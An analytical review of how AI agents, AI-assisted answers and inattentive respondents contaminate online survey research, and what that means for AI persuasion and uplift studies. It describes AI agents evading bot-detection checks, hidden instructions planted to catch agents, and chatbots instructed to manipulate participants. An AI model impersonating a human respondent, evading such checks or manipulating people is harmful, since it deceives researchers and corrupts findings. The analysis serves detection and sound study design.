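Some checks rarely reject genuine participants. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) describes a visual test in which people find a hidden value. Of 182 managers recruited through Prolific, 181 passed, taking about 11 seconds on average. Managers are probably more comfortable with computers than most participants, so the false positive rate could be higher in other samples.

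Wrongly excluding genuine participants can change a study's result even when it affects both arms equally. Suppose that a third of genuine participants speak English as a second language, and that a chatbot moves them by two points and everyone else by six. The average effect is 4.7 points. If a check removes half of the second-language speakers and nobody else, the measured effect rises to 5.2 points. That figure is accurate for the remaining participants, but they include a smaller share of second-language speakers than the population the researchers set out to study.

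## How common are fraud and AI use on the platforms now?

Outside MTurk, recent estimates of AI use in online studies vary from 1% or less to 45%, mainly because researchers counted different things. The lowest estimate covers only AI agents that complete a whole survey, while the highest includes everyone who copied or pasted anything on one page. AI agents still seem to be rare on the best panels. AI-assisted answers are probably more common, and inattentive people may damage the data more than either.

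MTurk did worst in every comparison that included it. The platform closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), but its rates still matter for judging older studies. All the estimates below predate the closure, so they can't show whether people who ran fraudulent accounts on MTurk have since moved to other platforms.

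### Two counts of AI agents

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 people in 13 samples from 10 platforms. Their main test automatically checked the software environment in which each respondent took the survey. It flagged 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform.

Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, concluded that even the flagged responses probably came from scripted bots rather than language models. Gordon told Retraction Watch that these responses showed low consistency, comprehension and honesty, whereas three chatbots that the team ran through the survey beat humans on nearly every measure. That explanation is plausible, but we can infer little from it about any agents the check missed. An agent good enough to pass the check would probably also give good answers, so the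 study would count it as a high-quality human respondent.

The check scored perfectly on 125 test surveys, but these came from only five agents, each run 25 times, and Prolific's own engineers had built one of them. Repeated runs of the same agent tend to leave the same traces, so the test was closer to five trials than to 125. False alarms are less of a worry, because the check flagged so few participants outside MTurk that it can't often misclassify humans as software.

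*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates. The researchers gave 12 tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, then kept the five that people rarely failed and commercial agents often failed. One checked for unnatural typing, such as very even keystrokes or odd patterns of pasting. Another asked questions that are easy for software but hard for most people. Two hid instructions in transparent text, and the last was reCAPTCHA v3, which scores how a visitor behaves on the page. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one test as potential AI.

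| Source of respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five | Implied share of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% | – |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
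| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

The last column is a correction for false positives:

share of agents = (failure rate − 2.4%) / (100% − 2.4%)

The formula assumes that the tests catch every agent and that people at home fail as rarely as people in person. The second assumption is doubtful because research assistants ran the in-person sessions, while someone at home can look up an answer or paste one in. The column therefore probably overstates the number of detectable agents.

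If the rates in the column were right and agents ignored the treatment, Prolific's rate would lower power in the running example from 81% to 78%, and the Qualtrics panel's rate would lower it to 64%.

The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was not statistically significant, and Zhang, Walatka and colleagues describe the two as comparable. But this null result is based on 12 failures on Prolific and five in person. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about zero to 7.5 percentage points, so Prolific may have had no agents or a modest number of them.

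In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary in the same journal, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) go beyond the data when they treat the range of 6% to 41% as evidence that AI bots have significantly penetrated all major platforms. The original paper doesn't equate a failed test with an agent, and its figure for Prolific is weak evidence that there are any agents there.

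### Why the two counts differ

The gap on MTurk is too large to be due to chance. A failure rate of 41% among 100 respondents has a 95% interval of about 31% to 51%. Gordon's highest MTurk figure, 16% of about 400 responses, has an interval of about 12% to 20%.

Much of the gap probably comes from people who ask a chatbot the question and paste in its reply. They are humans using ordinary browsers, so they should pass a check for automated software. The typing test may well flag them, and it accounted for 37 of the 41 failures on MTurk.

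The threshold matters more on Prolific. The typing test alone flagged three people out of 200, which is close to Gordon's ceiling of 1%. Two more failed the difficult questions, and another seven failed only when the researchers added a hidden instruction to choose a particular unlikely answer. Some of those seven may have been agents, or people who pasted the page into a chatbot, but a careless person could also have picked that answer by accident.

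Recruitment may also have contributed. According to Retraction Watch, Gordon's team recruited people with high approval ratings, which could have kept out some of the accounts that other researchers encounter.

These explanations may not account for the whole difference. On Clickworker and the Qualtrics panel, about one person in ten failed the typing test alone. Either many people there were pasting in text, or Gordon's check missed agents that the typing test caught. Researchers would have to run both tests on the same respondents to find out which.

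### AI-assisted answers

In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey on privacy and drones to 50 people on Prolific and 49 on MTurk, all with approval ratings above 98%. They suspected AI use if someone copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, pasted something for every written question, or admitted using AI. They suspected 8% of the Prolific group and 83.7% of the MTurk group.

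The Prolific figure represents four suspected AI users, and its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 19%. In two further Prolific groups, one with a longer survey and one whose members had promised not to use AI, the rates were 2% and 0%. Across all three groups, five of 150 people were suspected of using AI. The MTurk figure is also imprecise, but it is too far above Prolific's for chance to plausibly explain the difference. It is also much higher than an earlier estimate, cited by Xu and Malkin, that 33–46% of MTurk workers used AI when asked to summarise a text.

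Only 67% of suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about what they had just read, compared with 91% of the others, although chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people gave a chatbot the questions that required written answers and clicked carelessly through the rest. If so, a persuasion study could collect thoughtful-looking text and meaningless slider ratings from the same person. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on MTurk and 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific, so this is nearly a comparison between platforms, and MTurk workers might have done worse on the question with or without AI.

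*Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) reports a much higher figure for Prolific. In its survey of about 800 users, 34% said they had used AI. Stanford Graduate School of Business says these people had used language models in *some* of their survey work, so the share of answers involving AI in a typical study would be lower. If a third of members used AI in one study out of ten, about 3% of responses would involve it. But people may under-report their AI use. Nobody in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups admitted using AI, including the five whose copying and pasting suggested that they had.

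*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports, as an illustration, a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. Some of the answers had obviously come from a language model, but people also copy text for innocent reasons, such as looking up a word.

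For the main study, which had about 1,000 participants, the researchers blocked pasting and added other checks. They found that 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, 2.7% had a low reCAPTCHA score, 1.6% followed a hidden instruction to write "hazelnut", and 0.2% failed to get past a "not a robot" checkbox. Of the 16 people who wrote "hazelnut", only two had low reCAPTCHA scores, so those two checks mostly flagged different people. Even with no overlap, the four checks would have flagged about 9% of the sample. The new measures may have discouraged AI use, but the drop from 45% in the pilot also shows how loosely the pilot had defined AI use.

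### The dispute over how serious the threat is

After Westwood showed that an AI agent could pass standard survey checks, critics replied that nobody had shown such agents in use on real platforms. Westwood and Samuel Frederick then audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to detect AI, and argued in a 2026 letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that contamination was "real and substantial". Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that people rushing for their payment are probably still the most common problem. But he argues that groups that sell accounts as a business can build a convincing agent, since a professor of government can.

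Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this argument does not distinguish between AI-assisted answers, agents that a person sets to work on a single survey, and agents that operate inside a panel with no human involved. They consider operating inside a panel far harder, because the agent would need an account with a credible history and would have to keep the same identity across studies while the panel compared its device and behaviour with those of other members. Westwood's agent passed the checks in Westwood's own survey, which did not test any of this. Litman, the CloudResearch cofounder, said that passing those checks was much easier than getting past a panel's defences.

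Rothschild and colleagues also criticise the audit in their reply. They see no sign that Westwood and Frederick first took steps known to reduce AI-assisted answers, so the audit may have found a higher rate than a careful researcher would. The letter also lacked the survey questions, sampling procedure and analysis code.

The argument about managed panels applies better to someone running hundreds of agents under false identities than to a genuine member who switches on an agent in their own browser. That member has a real identity, an ordinary device and perhaps years of good work on record, so the panel has to recognise the agent from its behaviour alone. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues tested a similar case in which a person helped the agent. With that help, ChatGPT's Atlas browser got past all five tests in a third of its runs, though a flaw in the survey's design may have made detection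 harder.

Cost offers some protection against AI agents for now. Gordon, in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, argues that surveys pay too little to justify the effort, especially when a platform allows one account per person and bans anyone it catches. Once finished, the most evasive agent in Zhang and Walatka's study was never caught, but it lost money. Its designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, though they did not try to beat reCAPTCHA, to avoid breaking browsers' terms of use. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every dollar it earned, so its running cost would have to fall by 84% to break even. Tchernichovski and Jacoby do not find this very reassuring, because AI agents have been getting cheaper so quickly.

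Several of the people in this dispute have a financial interest in it. Prolific funded Gordon's study and created its detection tool. Two of the study's authors work for the company and a third once advised it. The academic authors told Retraction Watch that the company had not paid them. Gordon also co-wrote the five-author reply to Westwood, and Rothschild once advised Prolific. The reply discloses both connections. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026, and its authors then published it themselves.

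Westwood declined an invitation to join Gordon's study, saying that Prolific had a financial stake and that outsiders could not examine its detector. Rothschild and colleagues complain that Westwood has not released the agent's code. Outside researchers therefore can't properly test the agent against the detector. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, notes that nobody has independently validated the platforms' defences against people trying to beat them.

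Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, who all work at universities and have published their data and materials, also found the lowest failure rate on Prolific and the highest on MTurk. The ranking of those two platforms therefore doesn't depend on Prolific's own research, but the claim that agents make up no more than 1% of respondents outside MTurk still depends on that research.

### Inattentive people may matter more

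Gordon and colleagues also compared the *human* respondents on seven measures of behaviour. First-party panels did best on nearly all of them, marketplaces that resell access to other panels did worst, and hybrids fell in between. These differences were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers. Prolific runs a first-party panel, so it benefits from this result, but the result fits an older finding that acquiescence was stronger on Lucid than on a more carefully managed panel.

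The size of the difference depends on what counts as good data. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, reports that each respondent who met a "90% quality threshold" cost $8.26 on first-party panels and $74.43 on marketplaces. If these figures are the price per respondent divided by the share who qualified, the standard was very strict. Marketplace respondents were cheaper to recruit, so they must have qualified less than a ninth as often as first-party respondents. That means at least 89% of them failed, probably including many honest people who were only a little careless. The ranking of the two sources is more believable than the ninefold difference in cost.

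### Nobody counted puppet accounts outside MTurk

None of these studies measures how common puppet accounts are on the platforms that researchers now use. Tests for AI can't show this either. The puppeteers in the 2022 password experiment seem to have worked by hand, and a person running puppet accounts by hand from an ordinary browser could pass every test in Gordon's study and in Zhang and Walatka's.

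The closest thing to a measurement is a comparison of IP addresses. Xu and Malkin found that 40.8% of their MTurk participants shared the first three of the four numbers in their IP address with someone else in the sample, which may indicate coordinated work. None of the 50 Prolific participants did, which is mildly encouraging, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Neighbours can also have similar addresses, and someone running several accounts can use a VPN to give each a different one.

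Small samples also tend to miss puppets. Two accounts belonging to the same person are unlikely to both appear among 50 participants unless the puppeteer deliberately enters both. A study that recruits tens of thousands of people from one country could include many of a puppeteer's accounts by chance.

Even after adding new checks, Rilla, Werner and colleagues received identical nonsensical answers from a few supposedly different participants on Prolific. These participants had not tried to copy or paste, had perfect reCAPTCHA scores and had ignored the hidden instruction. One person may have typed the same answer from several accounts, or several people may have retyped the same chatbot's reply.

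## Could fraud explain null results in persuasion studies?

Fraud is unlikely to explain most of the null results in recent studies of AI persuasion, because the same samples usually also show clear effects. The findings most vulnerable to fraud are small differences, such as those between two models, and results that narrowly miss statistical significance. Fraud can also lower an estimate below a fixed danger threshold without producing a null result.

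### Large experiments with clear effects

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest body of evidence. Prolific drew on its waitlist to recruit participants for the experiments. UK adults rated their agreement with political opinions, discussed those opinions with one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. Anyone who failed a writing test before random assignment could not take part.

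People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 percentage points further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. The figure was 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, at slightly different rates across conditions, but counting them as unmoved left the key results much the same. A month after the first study, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. People who had moved the slider only to please the researcher would have had little reason to do so again without a chatbot.

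The paper's total of 76,977 participants combines three studies run between December 2024 and May 2025. A February 2026 correction distinguished the number of responses from the number of distinct people, so the total is not a count of individuals. Treating each response as a separate person may make estimates look more precise than they are.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran similar experiments around three national elections. In the US experiment, 2,306 people from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale of candidate preference, the two groups ended 2.88 points apart (95% interval 2.02 to 3.74). In a supplementary analysis that excludes 65 people who failed an attention check, the gap is 2.98 points (2.13 to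 3.83).

That is about what the mixture formula predicts if those 65 people ignored the chatbot, since 2.98 × 2,241/2,306 is 2.90. But removing 3% of the sample was unlikely to change the result much, and a careful puppeteer or an AI agent would probably have passed the check. If another 20% of the sample had ignored the chatbot unnoticed, the genuine effect would be about 3.7 points.

The published results also allow a rough upper limit on random clicking. In the American experiment, the statistical model, which includes people's first ratings, accounts for 93.8% of the variance in their second ratings, leaving an unexplained variance of about 113. Someone who placed both sliders at random would contribute about 1,600 on average, so random clickers could make up at most 7% of the sample, even if everyone else were perfectly predictable. The same method gives a looser limit of about a fifth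 for the Canadian and Polish experiments. The calculation sets no limit on people who put the slider back where it was, because they make the ratings more consistent.

In Canada and Poland, the gap between the groups was about ten points. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot not to use facts and evidence, the gap fell to about four points in Canada and two in Poland. Someone who follows whichever side the chatbot takes should move about as far in either version, so much of the original effect probably came from people who had read the arguments.

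### Ratios, differences and thresholds

If fraudulent respondents ignore every treatment, they shrink all the average effects in a sample by the same factor, 1 − π, where π is their share of the sample. If 20% of participants in the British experiments had ignored GPT-4o, its effect on the others would have been 14.7 points instead of 11.8 for the March 2025 version, and 10.8 instead of 8.6 for an August 2024 version. The newer version is about 36% more persuasive with or without this correction.

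A fixed threshold gives no such protection. If a safety team had decided that 13 points was dangerous, the newer version would exceed that threshold among genuine participants but not in the full sample. The difference between the versions would also shrink from 3.9 points to 3.1 while the random error stayed about the same, so detecting it would take 1.56 times as many people.

Respondents who try to please can make this harder to notice. If the 20% had instead moved ten points towards whatever any chatbot argued, the measured effects would be 13.8 and 10.6 points. Both would be nearly right, but the gap between the versions would still be a fifth too small.

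Google DeepMind uses odds ratios in its manipulation studies. How much fraud shrinks an odds ratio varies with what the fraudulent respondents do. Suppose that 12% of genuine participants donate to a cause after reading cards, that 24% donate after talking to a chatbot, and that 35% of the respondents in each arm are fraudulent.

| Fraudulent respondents | Donate after cards | Donate after chatbot | Odds ratio |
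|---|---|---|---|
| None in the sample | 12.0% | 24.0% | 2.32 |
| Never donate | 7.8% | 15.6% | 2.18 |
| Donate half the time | 25.3% | 33.1% | 1.46 |
| Always donate | 42.8% | 50.6% | 1.37 |

The three contaminated samples have the same gap of 7.8 percentage points but very different odds ratios. A puppeteer who wants money will presumably keep the bonus in both arms, which hardly affects the odds ratio for donations. Signing a petition is free, so people who agree to everything can distort the odds ratio for petitions far more.

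### Personalisation

Many people worry that AI will persuade by microtargeting, or using information about each person to tailor arguments to them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. They put participants' first ratings and written reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on data that also included nine personal details such as age and party, and used a second model with the same information to choose the most promising reply. Taken together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point in any study.

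That is close to null compared with the average persuasive effect of 9.4 points. Fraud could have hidden a three-point benefit from personalisation only if 86% of the sample had ignored the chatbot. The other 14% would then have had to move by an average of 66 points to produce that average effect, which is not credible.

Fraud can reduce the measured benefit of personalisation without reducing the overall persuasive effect. Someone who lies about their age and politics may still read every message, but the model will have tailored those messages to a different sort of person. The ratio of the personalisation benefit to the overall effect would then be unreliable. This probably wasn't the main problem here, because the method that used only ratings and written reasons did about as well as the methods that used personal details.

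A more likely explanation is that the comparison was weak. A chatbot with no profile can still adapt to what a person types, so both groups received some personalisation. This might also explain why an earlier team, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, found messages tailored to people's psychological profiles significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. A written message can't adjust to a reply, so a profile may help it more.

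The Polish experiment produced a true null result on personalisation, but its sample was too small to settle the question. Without personalisation, the gap between the groups was 1.6 points smaller, with an interval from 6.0 points smaller to 2.9 points larger. With only about 520 people in each version, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 6.4 points or more. Allowing for 20% contamination would raise the estimate from 1.6 points to 2.0, a small change compared with the width of the interval.

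### Differences between models and prompts

Large enough crowdsourced samples can reveal differences between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people from Prolific and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the first study, Claude Sonnet 4 raised support for giving illegal immigrants cheaper in-state college tuition by 22 percentage points, compared with 19 for Grok 4 and 14 for a campaign video.

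Smaller studies often find no difference, and their size is usually enough to explain this without fraud. The Canadian experiment compared three model families using 766 people. The GPT model's effect was 11 points and DeepSeek's was 0.4 points smaller, but the interval for the difference ran from 6.8 points smaller to 6.0 points larger. Either model could be much more persuasive than the other.

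*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) reports that beliefs shifted by an average of 15.8 points in conversations with GPT-4o and 15.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini sample had 115 people, too few to reliably detect a difference smaller than about a quarter of a standard deviation, even against an unlimited comparison group. The measure is also a poor guide to persuasion, because it counts movement in any direction. On a 100-point scale, two random slider positions are 33 points apart on average. If a fifth of the sample had clicked at random, they would have contributed nearly seven of the 15.8 points and made any two models look more alike.

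A null result can also be an average of opposite effects. Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling models to argue with facts and evidence made them 2.3 points more persuasive than a basic instruction did. Chen and colleagues used the same prompt in their first study and found no overall benefit. The prompt seems to have made GPT-4.1 less persuasive, cutting its effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7, while the other three models gained 0.7 to 1.8 points. Those gains could be due to chance, but the loss probably isn't. Respondents who ignore the chatbot can shrink a benefit but can't turn it into a loss, and random assignment should give each model a similar share of them.

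Very small effects may appear in one study and vanish in another, even when both recruit participants the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would persuade, and used it to choose among replies from commercial chatbots. This changed persuasion by −0.08 points in their second study and +0.80 in their third. Between the two studies, they changed some of the chatbots and gave the model more replies to choose from, which could explain the difference without fraud.

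### Ceilings and fading effects

A treatment can't raise a rating that is already at the top of the scale. Lin and colleagues asked people how likely they were to vote, and the median answer in the American experiment was 100%. Among Harris supporters who started below 100%, the pro-Harris chatbot raised the figure by 5.2 points compared with the pro-Trump one. Among those already at 100%, the difference was only 0.5 points.

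The same ceiling probably contributed to null results in Canada, where neither chatbot significantly changed its own side's likelihood of voting. Canadians who started below the median did become about 5.5 points more likely to vote. But that figure compares their later answers with their earlier ones, and low first answers tend to rise when people are asked again, even without a treatment. The American comparison is more convincing because random assignment created the two groups.

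Effects also fade. More than a month after the American experiment, the gap in candidate preference was about a quarter of its original size and no longer statistically significant. Lin and colleagues had simulated this situation with no fraudulent respondents. The immediate effect was significant in 83% of their simulations, but the difference between the groups at follow-up was significant in only 41%.

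### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues found that effects varied greatly by topic. The table gives the odds of each outcome after talking to a chatbot instructed to manipulate, relative to reading cards, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Topic | Belief became much stronger | Belief switched sides | Commitment in principle | Commitment of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
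| Finance | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

Five of the 12 intervals include 1, and three of those are for health. Fraud is a poor explanation for the most striking of these null results, that the chatbot strengthened health beliefs no more than the cards did. The chatbot strengthened beliefs in 59% of cases in health, 56% in public policy and 49% in finance. Health stands out because the cards also strengthened beliefs in 58% of cases, compared with 17% in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may have found the health cards, presented as focus-group reviews, more appealing than the finance cards, which gave analysts' views.

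Participants also rated the health chatbot as less helpful and more repetitive than the others. People who agree with every statement would have rated it high on both, so this is evidence that many participants paid attention. Another version of the health chatbot had the same goal but no instructions to use manipulative tactics, and it strengthened beliefs *less* often than the cards (odds ratio 0.73). If some respondents ignored both the chatbot and the cards, the true odds ratio would be even further below one.

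The in-principle result for finance is much more vulnerable to respondents who agree to anything. Participants could ask to speak to a financial adviser, and 19.7% did so after the chatbot, compared with 17.0% after the cards. If a tenth of each arm would have agreed to anything, removing those people would raise the odds ratio from 1.20 to 1.44 and lower the p-value from about 0.10 to 0.02, before any correction for multiple tests. There is no direct evidence that so many people answered this way, but 7% of an unscreened Lucid sample said yes to nearly everything.

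Comparisons between countries can instead show a false difference. Indian participants were more likely than British and American ones to commit to an action on health and public policy, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. That could reflect real differences between the populations, differences in how the studies worked locally, or a greater tendency among Indian participants to agree. Random assignment can't separate these explanations because participants aren't randomly assigned to countries.

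The null result that mattered most for a safety decision came from a much smaller study, which compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the 421 people who talked to a model were split equally between the two, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 14 percentage points or more in an outcome that half of them showed. With 35% contamination, the difference among genuine participants would have to be about 21 points to be detected as reliably. Google DeepMind found that the newer model used manipulative tactics more often, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective. Inattentive participants could help to produce this pattern, because software can count the tactics in messages they don't read, even though those messages can't change their beliefs.

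The larger studies are somewhat reassuring. When Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of the chatbot, the instructions to manipulate made a significant difference to one belief measure in finance and both in health, but to none in public policy. So the method can detect some differences in effectiveness, though perhaps not small ones.

### Transcripts as evidence of engagement

Unlike most survey experiments, a chat study produces a transcript of what each person did during the treatment. The transcript can often distinguish an attentive person who remained unconvinced from someone who typed "ok" five times and repeated their first rating, even though the two look the same in the ratings alone.

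Participants in the British experiments could stop after two turns and still receive their full payment, but they stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. This suggests that most were not rushing to get paid, although the average could include a minority who left as soon as they could. In both of Chen and colleagues' studies, the median participant typed 68 words over the whole conversation, while the chatbot produced more than 600. These participants may still have been attentive, since a person can read a long message carefully and reply in one line.

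Researchers should be wary of excluding participants for poor transcripts. The conversation is part of the treatment, so this is post-treatment exclusion, and a dull chatbot will draw more short replies than a gripping one. In studies like Google DeepMind's, the control group reads cards and leaves no transcript, so researchers can't apply the same rule to both arms.

Long, thoughtful replies can also mislead, because the participant talking to the study's AI may be an AI agent too. The transcript will then look better than most human ones, and if the agent guesses the hypothesis, it may exaggerate the effect instead of hiding it.

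An AI agent taking a participant's place may also change how the persuading model behaves. When Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, 64.5% of the manipulative chatbot's messages contained manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% in conversations with people. They attribute the gap mainly to the way simulated participants interact, although they could also give the chatbot more aggressive instructions when no human was involved. If a tenth of the human conversations had been with such agents, the measured rate would have risen from 30.3% to about 34%, making the model look more manipulative without persuading any more people.

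Studies that compare AI with human persuaders have a further weakness, because the humans can secretly use AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people from Prolific to take a quiz or to steer quiz takers towards particular answers, right or wrong. Quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points (4.7 to 10.6). If a fifth of the human persuaders had copied their arguments from an equally persuasive chatbot, the gap between AI and unaided humans would be about 9.5 points.

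Liu and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers, so anyone who followed a misleading persuader just to please the researchers would have lost money. That makes false agreement less likely, but it also gives people a reason to look up the answers, even though the study banned AI tools. A quiz taker who asks a chatbot will usually answer correctly whoever is doing the persuading, which narrows the gap between Claude and the human persuaders. When the persuaders argued for the right answer, that gap was only 3.5 points. Secret use of AI could have contributed to that, but quiz takers already followed the humans 85% of the time, so Claude had little room to do better.

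## Could fraud explain null results in uplift studies?

Fraud can hide an effect more easily in an uplift study than in a persuasion study, because control participants can secretly use AI. But most of the main null results published so far have better explanations, such as small samples and participants who struggled to get useful help from the AI.

### What hidden AI use does to the result

Suppose that AI raises everyone's chance of a correct answer by the same amount, U. If a share c of the control arm secretly uses an AI as good as the study's, the control average rises by c × U. If a share a of the treatment arm gets no benefit, the treatment average falls by a × U. The difference between the arms is then:

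measured uplift = (1 − c − a) × U

Suppose people answer 40% of questions correctly without AI and 55% with it, a true uplift of 15 points. If 30% of the controls secretly use AI, the control arm averages 44.5%. If 20% of the treated participants ignore the AI, the treatment arm averages 52%. The study then measures an uplift of 7.5 points, half the true figure. With 200 people per arm, its statistical power falls from about 86% to about 32%.

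| Controls secretly using AI (c) | Treated participants getting no benefit (a) | Measured uplift (points) | Power with 200 per arm | People per arm needed to restore 86% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 15.0 | 86% | 200 |
| 10% | 10% | 12.0 | 68% | 315 |
| 13% | 16% | 10.7 | 57% | 401 |
| 30% | 20% | 7.5 | 32% | 815 |
| 50% | 20% | 4.5 | 15% | 2,275 |

Whether a respondent should count as contamination depends on the research question. A respondent who never opens the chat window tells us nothing about the AI. But a study of public access should include people who sincerely try the AI without success, because their failures are part of what happens when the public can use it.

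The formula also assumes that the AI control participants secretly use is only as good as the one in the study. A safety team may be testing an older or smaller model while control participants have the best commercial chatbots on their phones. If the outside chatbot raises a control participant's score from 40% to 80%, and 30% of controls use it, the control arm averages 52%. The treatment arm in the example also averages 52%, so the measured uplift would be zero even though the real uplift is 15 points.

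A person with accounts in both arms doesn't need an outside chatbot, because they can type the answers that the study's AI gives their treatment account into their control account.

Control participants can also receive AI help without breaking any rule. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that the web contains AI-written text. A control group with "internet access only" may therefore receive a weaker version of the treatment.

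Lazy participants can instead inflate the measured uplift. On four-option questions, a participant who makes no effort guesses in the control arm and gets 25% right. In the treatment arm, the same participant pastes each question into the chatbot provided and gets 70% right, which is the chatbot's score on its own. If 20% of the sample behaves like this and everyone else gains 15 points, the study measures an uplift of 21 points. Inattentive respondents usually weaken the measured effect in a persuasion study, but they may exaggerate it in an uplift study.

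### How many control participants use AI?

The best estimate comes from *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), an online experiment run in Argentina in late 2025. The researchers asked 1,174 adults from three survey panels to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. They gave a random half a chat window with GPT-4.1. They told everyone not to consult outside sources, and a warning appeared whenever someone left the page.

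In the control arm, 31% of participants left the page anyway. To find out which of them had used AI, the researchers saved a copy of each answer every minute. They found direct evidence of AI use, such as emojis or leftover pieces of a chatbot conversation, for 6% of the control arm. For another 7%, the word count jumped suddenly, as it did for people who used the study's assistant. That makes c about 13%. Since 84% of the treatment arm used the assistant, a is about 16%. The middle row of the table uses these rates.

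The 13% could be too high or too low. Some of the sudden jumps may have come from people who drafted their answers in another program. But the researchers looked for AI use only among people who had left the page, so they would have missed anyone who read a chatbot's answer on a phone and typed it in.

If researchers know the rate of AI use in each arm, they can correct the measured effect by dividing it by the difference between the two rates. Access to the assistant raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among those with more. The differences in AI use were 70 and 71 percentage points, so the corrected effects are about 1.8 and 1.2 standard deviations. The corrected effects apply only to people who would use AI if the study provided it but not otherwise. They also depend on the AI that participants used secretly being about as helpful as the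 study's.

The uplift in this experiment was large enough to detect even with 13% of the controls using AI, but hidden use at that rate could hide smaller effects. Rates also vary between platforms. Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of their MTurk participants of using AI. If that share of a control arm used it, an uplift study would find at most a sixth of the true effect. More recently, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reached a much more reassuring conclusion about online research in general in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. But people have more reason to cheat on a hard test than on an ordinary survey, so the rate in an uplift study could be higher.

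### Paying for correct answers

A bonus for accuracy makes people try harder, but it also makes cheating more profitable. Cruces and colleagues offered up to 25,000 pesos (about $18) in gift cards for good performance on a task of about 20 minutes. That was more than 15 hours' pay at the Argentine minimum wage. They detected AI use in only 13% of the control arm, which is a little surprising given the size of the bonus.

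By the uplift formula, a bonus helps only if it lowers a, the share of the treatment arm that ignores the AI, by more than it raises c, the share of controls who use AI. Suppose that with flat pay, 30% of the treatment arm ignores the AI and no controls cheat by using it, so the study measures 70% of the true uplift. If a bonus cuts the share ignoring the AI to 10% but leads 25% of controls to use it, the study measures 65%, even though the answers would look more careful.

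Flat pay avoids this temptation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, could not rule out that controls used AI outside the study's platform. But most of the people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person for an hourly wage with no bonus, and the researchers argue that these staff had little or no reason to cheat. The staff also had little financial reason to keep working on a difficult question without AI, and if controls give up early, uplift looks larger.

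### Keeping AI out of the control arm

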